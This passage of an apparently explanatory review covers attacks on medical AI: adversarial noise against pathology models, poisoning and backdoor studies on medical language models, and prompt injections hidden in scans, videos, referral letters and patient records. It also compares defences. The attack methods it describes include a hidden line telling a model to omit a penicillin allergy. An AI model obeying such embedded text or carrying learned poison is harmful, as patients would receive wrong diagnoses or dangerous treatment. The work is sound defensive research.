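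The most serious challenge comes from pathology itself. Many developers now add a small classifier for their own task to a foundation model trained on a very large collection of slides. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a single faint noise pattern that disrupts such models whatever slide it covers. They developed it on one public transformer and tried it, unchanged, on six others.

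The adversarial pattern cut accuracy at recognising tissue types from 97.4 to 12.3 per cent on the model whose internals were used to make it. On other models, the drop ranged from 97.2 to 25.5 per cent in one case and from 96.4 to 48.7 per cent in another. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The pattern also worked on convolutional networks, cutting one network's accuracy on a separate set of images from 92.8 to 46.9 per cent.

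These results do not directly contradict those of 2022, because Wang and colleagues used a much stronger attack, which could change pixel values by up to 20. If both teams used the usual scales, this limit is roughly 50 times the largest change in the table of kidney and stomach results. Wang and colleagues still describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

Their experiment also complicates who should make the repair, because the noise corrupted the foundation model's features before they reached the small classifier. A developer who controls only that classifier cannot fix the fault at its source, so the foundation model's supplier, or a developer with its own copy of the model's weights, must do it. Keeping the product's design secret, as Bortsova and colleagues suggest, offers less protection if a noise pattern made on one public model works on so many others.

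Attacks also transfer to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) developed an attack on public models and tried it on six vision-language models without using their internals. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal. The researchers scored the attack on each model from 0 to 1, based on how well it both misled the model and left the image looking unchanged. It scored 0.67 on one general open model, about 0.4 on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.34 on MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason before answering.

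Ghosh and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives some resistance. Medical specialisation alone did not seem to help, since another medical model scored 0.57. However, with so few models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. Newer versions have replaced both commercial models. A language model did much of the scoring, although three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, checked a sample.

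### What robust training costs

Making a model resistant to attack tends to reduce its accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to faint patterns in medical images that people cannot interpret but that help predict the diagnosis. An attacker can reverse these patterns with tiny changes to the image, so a model that ignores them is harder to fool but has less information to work with.

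To show that the patterns are useful, the researchers altered each training image so that a first model mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a specialist, the images would look ordinary but wrongly labelled. A second model trained on these images alone could only have learned from the faint patterns, yet it correctly identified 59 per cent of unaltered tissue images, where guessing would give 11 per cent.

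They then trained models to rely on these patterns less, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y, f(x)) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's set of probabilities for image $x$, $y$ is the correct answer and $\delta$ is the worst small change an attack can find. The first term penalises wrong answers on the original image. The second term grows when the attack shifts the model's probabilities, and the researchers set its weight, $\beta$, to 5.

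Across five kinds of medical image, the method reduced ordinary accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. Under a strong attack with full access, the robust models classified 57 to 74 per cent of images correctly, while the ordinary models got almost none right. On the tissue images, ordinary accuracy fell from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent. If every error matters equally, the robust tissue model would make fewer mistakes overall only if an attacker altered more than roughly one image in six or seven, which seems very unlikely in a hospital.

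Robust training may also be worth its drawbacks because scanners produce imperfect images even when nobody attacks them. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the tissue images, the ordinary model got 25 per cent right and the robust one 46 per cent. Neither model is accurate enough to use on patients. The researchers also used tiny images, and they note that training on degraded images might narrow the gap.

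Papers on robustness rarely compare robust models with ordinary ones, so published figures often hide the loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models for everyday images. Their accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on which of four sets of tests was used. A developer that reports 84 per cent accuracy for a robust model should also report what the same network achieves without adversarial training.

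The extra computing time is more modest. In the small skin-lesion study *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, adversarial training took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. It reduced successful attacks by 58 per cent and accuracy on clean images by 12 per cent. Outside medicine, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method that takes about a third less time per pass through the data than an established method.

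Developers may also be able to harden a finished pre-trained model with less loss of accuracy than before. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests a new method on two models that recognise places from photographs. The models lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and got 47 and 55 per cent right under attack. Standard adversarial training gave no protection within the same 5-point limit. If the method works on medical images, late repairs could reduce accuracy less, though the developer would still have to validate the new model.

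### Audits and defences added afterwards

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, audited a convolutional network for chest X-rays with clinics in Nigeria in mind. A slight attack, made with full access to the model, reduced its accuracy from 89.3 to 62.0 per cent. Blurring the attacked images to remove the noise lowered accuracy further, to 34.7 per cent. A majority vote over five shifted or flipped copies of each image restored accuracy only to 72.7 per cent. The audit used 150 test images and a model that Gabriel and Yusuf had trained on only 600, so the exact figures are weak evidence about commercial products.

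Gabriel and Yusuf also suggest that clinical systems may already be failing in this way, because compression and scanner differences change pixels by similar amounts. But changes of similar size don't necessarily do similar damage, because the damage depends on how the changes are arranged. When Bortsova and colleagues shuffled their adversarial noise at random across the image, it barely affected the models at the strength used in their main tests. Ordinary faults are unlikely to produce a harmful arrangement by accident.

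Wang and colleagues had similar trouble adding defences to finished foundation models. Blurring stopped their original attack, but it removed detail that pathologists need and failed against an attack designed to account for it. They also trained a small add-on for each model to stabilise its features. It raised accuracy under attack from 12.3 to only 14.4 per cent on one model, and lowered accuracy from 48.7 to 10.0 per cent on another. They call for mandatory robustness tests before deployment and propose including their noise pattern in adversarial training.

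A separate program that detects the noise worked better. The larger of two versions caught 99.8 per cent of altered image patches, but it also wrongly flagged about 0.5 per cent of clean ones, and it had been trained to recognise this particular kind of attack.

Wang and colleagues recommend scanning the glass slide again after an alarm. If the new image is clean, someone probably altered the file after the first scan. If it also triggers the alarm, the laboratory can find out whether the fault lies in the scanner or the patient's slide by scanning a slide known to be clean. The laboratory can run these checks without the model's weights because it still has the tissue.

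## Poisoned medical text that standard tests did not reveal

The pathology researchers could measure how weak their classifiers were because they knew which attack to run. Poisoned text is harder to test for. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from public websites, and nobody reads all of it. A false claim in that collection may affect the model's answers on only a few topics.

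In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University reported a simulated data-poisoning attack in *Nature Medicine*. They put false medical articles into copies of a public training set and trained their own models on the altered copies. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, covers the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

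### Two thousand articles for five dollars

The training set was the Pile, which mixes ordinary web pages with curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical research. To see how exposed it was to poisoning, the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology site TechSpot reports that the Pile contained over 14 million references to them, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents. About 27.4 per cent of the medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. An attacker could plant text in those sources, but the figure doesn't measure how much of their text is already false. PubMed, though curated, still holds papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

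GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the 150,000 false articles in 24 hours. The team first replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on one of the three fields with these articles. The resulting models repeated misinformation on the targeted topics and also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

The team then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still did damage. In a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, the researchers describe replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent.

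This last result is less certain than the headlines suggested. Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, so a difference this large would appear about one time in 26 even if the poisoning had no effect. Carew also notes that the team used only one training set. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001 per cent dose, but unpoisoned models also make mistakes, so this figure doesn't show how much the poisoning increased the error rate.

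### Whether more data dilutes the poison

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The estimate assumes that poisoning 20 times as much training data takes 20 times as many articles.

That assumption may overstate how hard poisoning is. To check it, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger phrase, in this case by producing gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion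 parameters, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent.

The same thing happened in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an already trained model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

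The $5 attack might work on LLaMA 2 as it stands if false medical claims behaved like triggers, but they may not. An invented trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts the poison. False claims about vaccines are different because the clean data includes many true claims that contradict them, and a larger collection contains more of those.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to a false belief. They planted text that favoured one company over its rival; one of the three pairs was Pfizer and Moderna. When the poison made up 0.001 per cent of the training text, it shifted the preference of a 65-million-parameter model by 3 percentage points and that of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. The larger model was trained on 20 times as much poison, so the amount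 of poison may matter more than its share of the training text. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example.

Most of that effect disappeared after Graf and colleagues gave the models instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the largest model, the shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. But Alber and colleagues found instruction tuning ineffective against their medical misinformation. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. One of those earlier papers, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), suggests that gibberish backdoors can persist in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A supplier therefore can't assume that its ordinary later training will remove the effects of poisoned data from earlier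 training.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* extends the argument to hospitals. It estimates that an attack needs 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of data set size, and says radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators could insert them at work. It also estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, partly because privacy law makes it hard to compare patients across institutions, and that one poisoned foundation model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. These figures are projections, and the article rates its confidence in each of its eight scenarios as medium or low. Experiments on language models with trigger phrases are also weak evidence for a claim about X-ray classifiers.

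### Why the benchmarks looked normal

Alber and colleagues tested their poisoned models on five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The models did about as well as the clean ones. This matters more to the question of who should find such weaknesses than the exact rise in harmful answers does, because a hospital comparing two products by their scores could not tell which one was poisoned. Neither could a developer choosing a supplier's model to build on, or a regulator, even one that lists poisoning as a risk, as the FDA does.

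The result is unsurprising because a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, of which few or none may concern the poisoned topic. Other work has found the same pattern. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1 per cent of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained one model on false statements about capital cities and another on matching true statements. On a general test of 14,042 questions, the model trained on false statements scored 0.31 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

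Testers can ask a model directly about a topic they suspect was poisoned, but Tian and Rizoiu found that the answers can also mislead. They had models answer seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The models had never seen this game in training. In one small model, poisoning changed the choice from the correct city to the planted one in 63 cases. In 26 of those, the model still favoured the correct capital when asked directly. Later training on true statements restored the facts but not the decisions that depended on them. By analogy, a medical model might state a drug's side effects correctly and still recommend it to the wrong patient. A developer who retrains such a model and checks only the facts could declare it repaired too early.

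*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance alone can't be a primary safety signal. It recommends that both developers and health systems test models with deliberate misinformation and compare the models' outputs with biomedical knowledge bases.

### Checking each answer against known medicine

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the model unchanged and checks its output. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes".

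The program picks out the medical terms in the model's answer, identifies how the answer relates them, and looks for that relation in the graph. If the relation isn't there, the program flags the statement as possible misinformation. For example, if a poisoned model writes that metformin treats measles, the program finds both terms in the graph but no "treats" relation between them, so it shows a warning before anyone acts on the answer.

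In the team's simulation the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models, as NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught ($R$) with the share of flags that are correct ($P$), was 85.7 per cent:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With $R$ at 0.919, this gives a $P$ of about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. (Artsi and colleagues give 81.3 per cent, which doesn't quite fit the other two figures.)

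The proportion of false alarms would probably be much higher in a hospital, because harmful statements should be rarer there than in a test built around them. If half the statements in the test were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of the harmless ones. If only one statement in 100 were harmful in daily use, 10,000 statements would then produce 92 correct warnings and about 2,200 false ones, and doctors would soon stop reading them. The real numbers depend on the mix in the test, but anyone planning to install such a check should first measure its false alarms on the hospital's own traffic.

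The check also depends on the graph being correct and up to date. It would flag a true statement about a drug approved last month as misinformation until someone added the drug to the graph. It also misses answers that leave out a dangerous interaction, because it can only look up relations that the answer states.

The graph-based method is practical because it doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data. NYU Langone says it works with any model, in near-real time, on consumer-grade hardware. A developer that rents a supplier's model, or a hospital with staff to maintain the graph, could run it without waiting for the supplier to admit a problem.

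### Filtering, retraining, screening or withdrawal

| Measure | Who can carry it out | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | The foundation-model supplier; the developer, for data it adds | Building the filters; losing useful text |
| Retrain the model | Whoever holds the weights and a clean data set | Computing, then fresh validation and distribution |
| Screen the outputs | Developer or hospital | Upkeep of the graph; staff time spent on false alarms |
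| Withdraw the model | Supplier, developer or hospital; a regulator can stop sales | Loss of the service |

Filtering is the only one of these measures that can stop the poison before a model learns it. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through by simulating false comments on copies of real web pages and running the pages through an open set of filters. They multiplied the chance that a page has comments, the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the text, and the chance that the page passes the filters:

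$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection, which is feasible with automated posting. The filters stopped about 94 per cent of the pages with planted comments and about 93 per cent of those with ordinary comments, so they were removing poor pages rather than false claims.

Graf and colleagues suggest that suppliers remove comments or treat them with more suspicion, and that website owners require people to log in before posting. Either step would make it harder to poison text through comments, but someone could still publish false articles on their own site.

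A developer that fine-tunes a model on its own medical data has a smaller collection to protect. *SCOUT* (2025) tested a defence for this stage on seven small medical chatbots. The defence lowered the attacks' success rates from a range of 31 to 100 per cent to a range of 0 to 52 per cent. That is a large improvement, but developers still need to check where their data came from.

Removing the poison from a trained model may require retraining it from scratch. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, at a speed that depended on how it had been planted. None of these studies gives the cost of full retraining, but it can be roughly estimated. Graf and colleagues report that training their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four nodes of H100 chips, which would cost less than $900 assuming eight chips per node and $3 per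 chip-hour. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 needs about 2,000 times as much computation, so retraining it would cost nearly $2 million, compared with under $100 to generate the articles for the attack. The retraining estimate excludes locating the poison and validating the new model for patients.

Developers could also retrain a model that was never poisoned. As an experiment, researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease called "bixonimania" and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then described it as real, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). A chatbot could have learned about the disease in training or found it by searching the web while answering. If it found the disease by searching, somebody only has to remove or block the source, not retrain the model.

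Many medical products consult a reference library, and an attacker can poison the library instead of the model. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant altered images and text in such a library without knowing what users will ask. In one case study, the rate at which poisoned material appeared among the top five results rose from 0.01 to 5 per cent. If the hospital runs the library, the hospital itself can delete the poisoned material. Hidden instructions in documents are a separate danger for the same products.

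Withdrawing a model is the only measure a hospital can take in minutes without understanding the fault. Artsi and colleagues describe hospitals that first run each new version alongside the old one, logging its answers without showing them to staff. These hospitals switch back automatically if monitoring finds a problem. This makes withdrawal much less disruptive, provided the older version was not trained on the same poisoned text. Alber and colleagues would have gone further and kept language models out of diagnosis and treatment until better safeguards existed.

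## Hidden instructions in scans and records read by language models

Prompt injection is harder to get rid of than poisoned data. A hospital can delete a poisoned document from its library or switch back to a model trained on clean text, but any new scan or letter can carry another prompt injection, even if the model itself is sound. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether text hidden in medical images could make general-purpose models overlook cancer. They knew of no earlier study of prompt injection in medicine.

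### Eighteen images of cancer

The team used 18 images, three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures of the gut, and stained tissue slides. Every image showed a conspicuous, laboratory-confirmed tumour. The models had to describe the image and fill in a short template. The team excluded Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images, leaving four models, all from 2024.

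The attacks were meant to make the model report a healthy organ. The researchers put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image, or in another image sent just before it. Text in an image was large and clear, tiny, or dark grey on near-black and so hard for a person to notice. The researchers tested each model on 54 attacked and 18 unaltered versions, three times each. The article's abstract gives a total of 594 attacks, but the counts behind the miss rates below add up to 509.

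| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

None of these models was fit to read scans unaided, since even the best one missed about a sixth of obvious tumours. The attacks still raised their miss rates by 35 to 67 percentage points.

Hiding the text made little difference with GPT-4o and Reka Core. With the Claude models, faint text worked less well than clear text, and the models may have failed to read it. The miss rate for Claude 3 Opus was 14 per cent with faint text and 69 per cent with clear text. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 33 per cent with faint text and 58 per cent with clear text. Instructions in a preceding image also did less harm.

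A physician scored the answers and counted an answer as harmless if it showed that the model had left out the tumour as instructed. This scoring is reasonable when a doctor reads the whole answer, but a system that stored only "no abnormality" would lose the warning.

### Surgical video and medical advice

All of those images showed cancer, so the experiment could not show whether hidden text can also cause false alarms. Some of the same researchers looked at this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). They gave four models 100 video clips and eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. False text shown throughout a clip reduced accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74 to 22 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65 to 24 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and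 from 70 to 16 per cent for Qwen 2.5-VL.

The attack could make a model report a bleed that wasn't there as well as miss a real one. On clips with no bleeding, text announcing a bleed cut Qwen's accuracy from 70 to 3 per cent. The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models often got these steps wrong too, so their reasoning might look consistent to a surgeon who read it.

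Attacks on medical advice succeeded even more often. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, in 12 simulated conversations with patients. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations and in 4 of 108 ordinary ones. Two turns later, 75 of the attacked conversations still contained the unsafe advice.

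The team then used a refined attack to try to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fifteen runs of one scenario show that the attack is possible but are little guide to how often it would work elsewhere.

This attack also differs from a hidden line in a document because it imitated a malicious browser extension that changes the patient's message before it leaves the computer. The model therefore received the instruction as if the patient had typed it, so training the model to disregard instructions in documents would not have guarded against it.

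### Agents that read patient records

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by searching a records system or sending a message. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces in 14 fields, including medicine, and attacked agents that were carrying out harmless tasks for honest users. An attack counted as successful only if it fully achieved its harmful goal in the simulated system. The table shows the results for medicine.

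| Model | Software running the agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 51.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agents | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenClaw | 65.9% |

GPT-5.2 did about equally badly in two different programs, while GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.2 when both ran in the same program. This suggests that the model mattered more than the software around it. However, Chen and colleagues had refined every attack against an agent running GPT-5.1 and kept only those that worked, which may have favoured attacks that work on closely related models. The attacks also included instructions planted in the descriptions of an agent's tools, which generally succeeded more often than instructions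 in documents, so the rates do not apply to letters and records alone.

None of these studies tested the newer models that the leading companies have since released. The nearest figure for a current model in medicine is for GPT-5.5, where about one attack in five still succeeded.

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, asked how far a developer can limit the damage without changing the model. Kearns started with an application in which one agent, with access to every tool and all the data, wrote reports on hospital visits, including Covid-19 cases. Kearns then split the work among four agents, gave each only the data it needed, blocked any tool not on that agent's list, and screened incoming requests for known signs of an attack. Kearns ran both versions with synthetic patient records on five small models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, and the mini and nano versions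 of GPT-4.1.

| Aim of the attack | Successes, original version | Successes, rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden settings | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved note | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis through a field in the record | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

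A developer can withhold tools that the agent doesn't need. But the agent has to read the record and state a diagnosis to do its job, so an attack that produces a false diagnosis needs no extra permission, and the altered report would look like any other. The most persistent attacks looked like notes from a doctor, and two of these worked on all five models in both versions.

The rebuilt version was also more accurate when nobody attacked it (86.5 per cent against 72.5 per cent), though its ordinary reports cost 5 to 20 per cent more. Protecting an agent this way therefore need not reduce accuracy the way adversarial training did for image classifiers. The comparison somewhat overstates the new design's advantage, because the original was very insecure. Kearns also scored the results alone, knowing which version had produced them, and sorted the attacks by aim only afterwards.

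### One referral letter, four chances to stop it

Suppose the hospital receives the referral letter for a new patient as a PDF, including the line in white type that instructs the model to omit the patient's penicillin allergy. Software extracts the text and discards its colour, so the hidden line looks like the rest. The summarising product adds the text to its own instructions and sends everything to the supplier's model. The model returns a summary that omits the allergy, and a doctor who relies on it prescribes penicillin.

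The supplier could have trained the model to treat anything in a document as information to report, never as an order. That would help against this letter. It would help much less if the attacker had written, in ordinary black type, that a specialist had ruled out the allergy, because that sentence is not an order and might also appear in an honest letter.

The developer could have compared the extracted text with what is visible on the page and held back any letter where the two differed. It could also have used a separate program to find every mention of an allergy and print the original wording beside the summary, where the model could not remove it. Kearns similarly proposes having ordinary software write test results into the report after the model has finished, and flag any sentence that contradicts them. Kearns has not tested this, and it works only for facts that the software can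 get from a source the attacker hasn't altered.

The hospital knows the most about where the letter came from. It could accept letters only from known senders over a secure connection, though a genuine practice may forward a document that someone else has tampered with. It could also compare the summary with the allergies in its own records, but it has no records for a new patient.

The doctor could have opened the letter, which still shows the allergy. Asking the patient would be better, because the answer depends on neither the letter nor the model. But some patients are unconscious or confused, and few other facts in a long record are as easy to check with one question. A doctor who reads every letter also saves no time by using the tool.

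No party could close the gap alone. The supplier can change the model but cannot know whether a clinical statement about this patient is true. The hospital may be able to find out, but it cannot change how the product handles the statement. The developer can build a check that uses the hospital's knowledge if the hospital gives the product access to its records and reports faulty summaries. Lee, Jun and colleagues also divide the work, asking regulators to require adversarial testing, institutions to audit unsafe outputs, and developers to build in resistance from the start.

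### Comparing the mitigations

| Mitigation | Who controls it | Evidence from medical tests | Can it be added after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore embedded instructions | The supplier, or a developer that holds the weights | Indirect: some newer models resist better | Yes, but the developer must validate the new model |
| Separate trusted from untrusted text | The developer | Promising, but not tested on its own | Yes, but it may mean rebuilding the product |
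| Limit what an agent may do | The developer; the hospital, through access rights | Good against forbidden actions, poor against false content | Yes, usually without changing the model |
| Clean incoming files | The developer or the hospital | Mixed; catches crude attacks | Yes, and it is among the easiest to add |
| Have a clinician review the output | The hospital and the clinician | Recommended, but not tested against these attacks | Yes, at a continuing cost in staff time |

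The case for training rests on comparisons between models, such as GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons cannot show how much the training contributed. Clusmann and colleagues found a further hint when they added a sentence asking the models to follow high ethical standards, and the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent. The same sentence did not protect the other three models, and neither did a second copy of the model acting as supervisor. The researchers credit Claude's training, but suppliers do not publish enough about their methods for anyone to check.

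Developers can add firmer instructions without waiting for the supplier, but the effect varies between models. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested this in *MPIB* on 13 open models, none of them among the leading models of 2026. Each model answered 64 clinical questions accompanied by a poisoned document. Telling the model to prioritize its developer's instructions over the document reduced seriously harmful answers from five to one on Qwen 2.5 72B, but increased them from 41 to 46 on MMed-Llama 3, a medical model.

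Separating the text goes further than telling the model which text to trust. Kearns describes CaMeL, a system that works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so nothing in a document can add a step or send data elsewhere. On a general test of agents, it completed most tasks with provable security but lost some usefulness. A summary still has to draw on the untrusted letter, so even perfect separation of this kind would not keep a false statement in the letter out of the summary. In Kearns's own design, the report-writing agent received retrieved notes only as structured results from another agent, but it received record fields directly. This may explain why attacks through notes became less successful while attacks through record fields did not.

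Limits on an agent are useful partly because they work even when the model is fooled. In six of the seven cases of tool misuse that Kearns's redesign prevented, the model still tried to use the forbidden tool and the software blocked it. Relying on the model to refuse is less safe. Chen and colleagues found that agents running on OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action before refusing. A hospital's own policy on agents can narrow their access further, for instance by letting them read prescriptions but not change them.

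The weakness of cleaning files, by contrast, is that it depends on recognising the attack. Kearns's screening rejected only 2 of 20 attacks placed in record fields, both crude commands. It missed instructions written like clinical notes and did not examine retrieved documents. Lee, Jang and Choi had a small language model rewrite the poisoned documents to remove instructions. Seriously harmful answers fell from 17 to 10 out of 64 with MedGemma 27B but rose from 41 to 48 with MMed-Llama 3.

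A filter that looks for commands would miss some poisoned material because it contains none. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that planted X-rays with contradictory reports in a reference library, which made two older models less accurate.

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions, but they did not test whether this would catch an attack. Lee, Jun and colleagues also ran their experiments without clinicians. Human reviewers may miss attacks, since radiologists mostly failed to notice fake X-rays until someone told them to look. A reviewer who sees only the summary has even less chance of noticing a missing allergy. Review is more likely to help if the software shows the doctor what to check, such as the sentence in the letter that the summary left out.

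*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* calls for several layers of defence once a model is in use. This approach is sensible, but developers have to test the layers together. When Lee, Jang and Choi combined a filter for the user's question with one for the documents, the combination did worse than a single measure on some models.

### Scores and how quickly they age

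A score for such weaknesses would make it easier for hospitals to compare products. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) proposes one for models that read medical images. Two language models rate the tested model from 0 (no impact) to 4 (critical) on eight points, including prompt injection, breaches of confidentiality, misinformation and the effect on medical decisions. The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 32.

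The total is convenient but can be misleading. A model gets the same number of points whether an attacker can easily slow it down or easily make it give a false diagnosis. The published risk bands also overlap, with "high" running from 11 to 25 and "critical" starting at 21, so a product scoring 23 would belong to both.

Lee, Jang and Choi instead score the harm that the answer could do to a patient. They rate each answer's severity from 0 to 4 and calculate a clinical harm event rate:

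$$\mathrm{CHER}_3 = \frac{\text{number of attacks that led to an answer of severity 3 or 4}}{\text{number of attacks}}$$

The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the severity threshold. On Qwen 2.5 72B, 53.1 per cent of attacks through documents led to answers of at least severity 2, but only 7.8 per cent reached severity 3. A buyer who saw only the first figure would think the model far more dangerous than a buyer who saw only the second.

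The scores also depend on the judge, another language model. About 27 per cent of its verdicts on answers given under attack were unusable, and the researchers counted these as unsafe, so the published rates may be too high. For attacks through documents, one alternative judge ranked the 13 models in much the same order (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical), but another's ranking was much less similar (0.46).

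Another objection is that a score applies only to the model tested, which may soon be replaced. Lee, Jun and colleagues acknowledge that updates may change their results. In the medical tests of agents, a score for GPT-5.2 would have been a poor guide to the same agent running GPT-5.5. A developer that rents its model may not even control when it changes.

To deal with changes in the model, Sadanandan and Behzadan automated the test so that anyone can repeat it with a single command, but this does not account for changes in the attacks. They selected their text attacks by trying them on Llama 3.2 11B, and a later model might resist those but fail against newer ones. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three of its attacked conversations, yet the refined attack succeeded four times out of five on the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

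A score is therefore more useful as a dated test result than as a permanent grade. It should be reported with the model version, the product's instructions, the set of attacks and the judge. The developer is best placed to repeat the test, because the model's supplier doesn't know the product's instructions and hospitals would each be repeating the same work. But the developer can retest in time only if the supplier announces each update before it takes effect, or lets developers stay on the old version until they have finished testing.

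## Flaws found after release: pacemakers, sequencers and imaging software

Once hospitals are using a product, a repair has to work and also reach them. Three American cases, involving pacemakers, gene sequencers and an archive for medical images, show how hard that can be. All three involve ordinary software flaws, not weaknesses that a model has learned.

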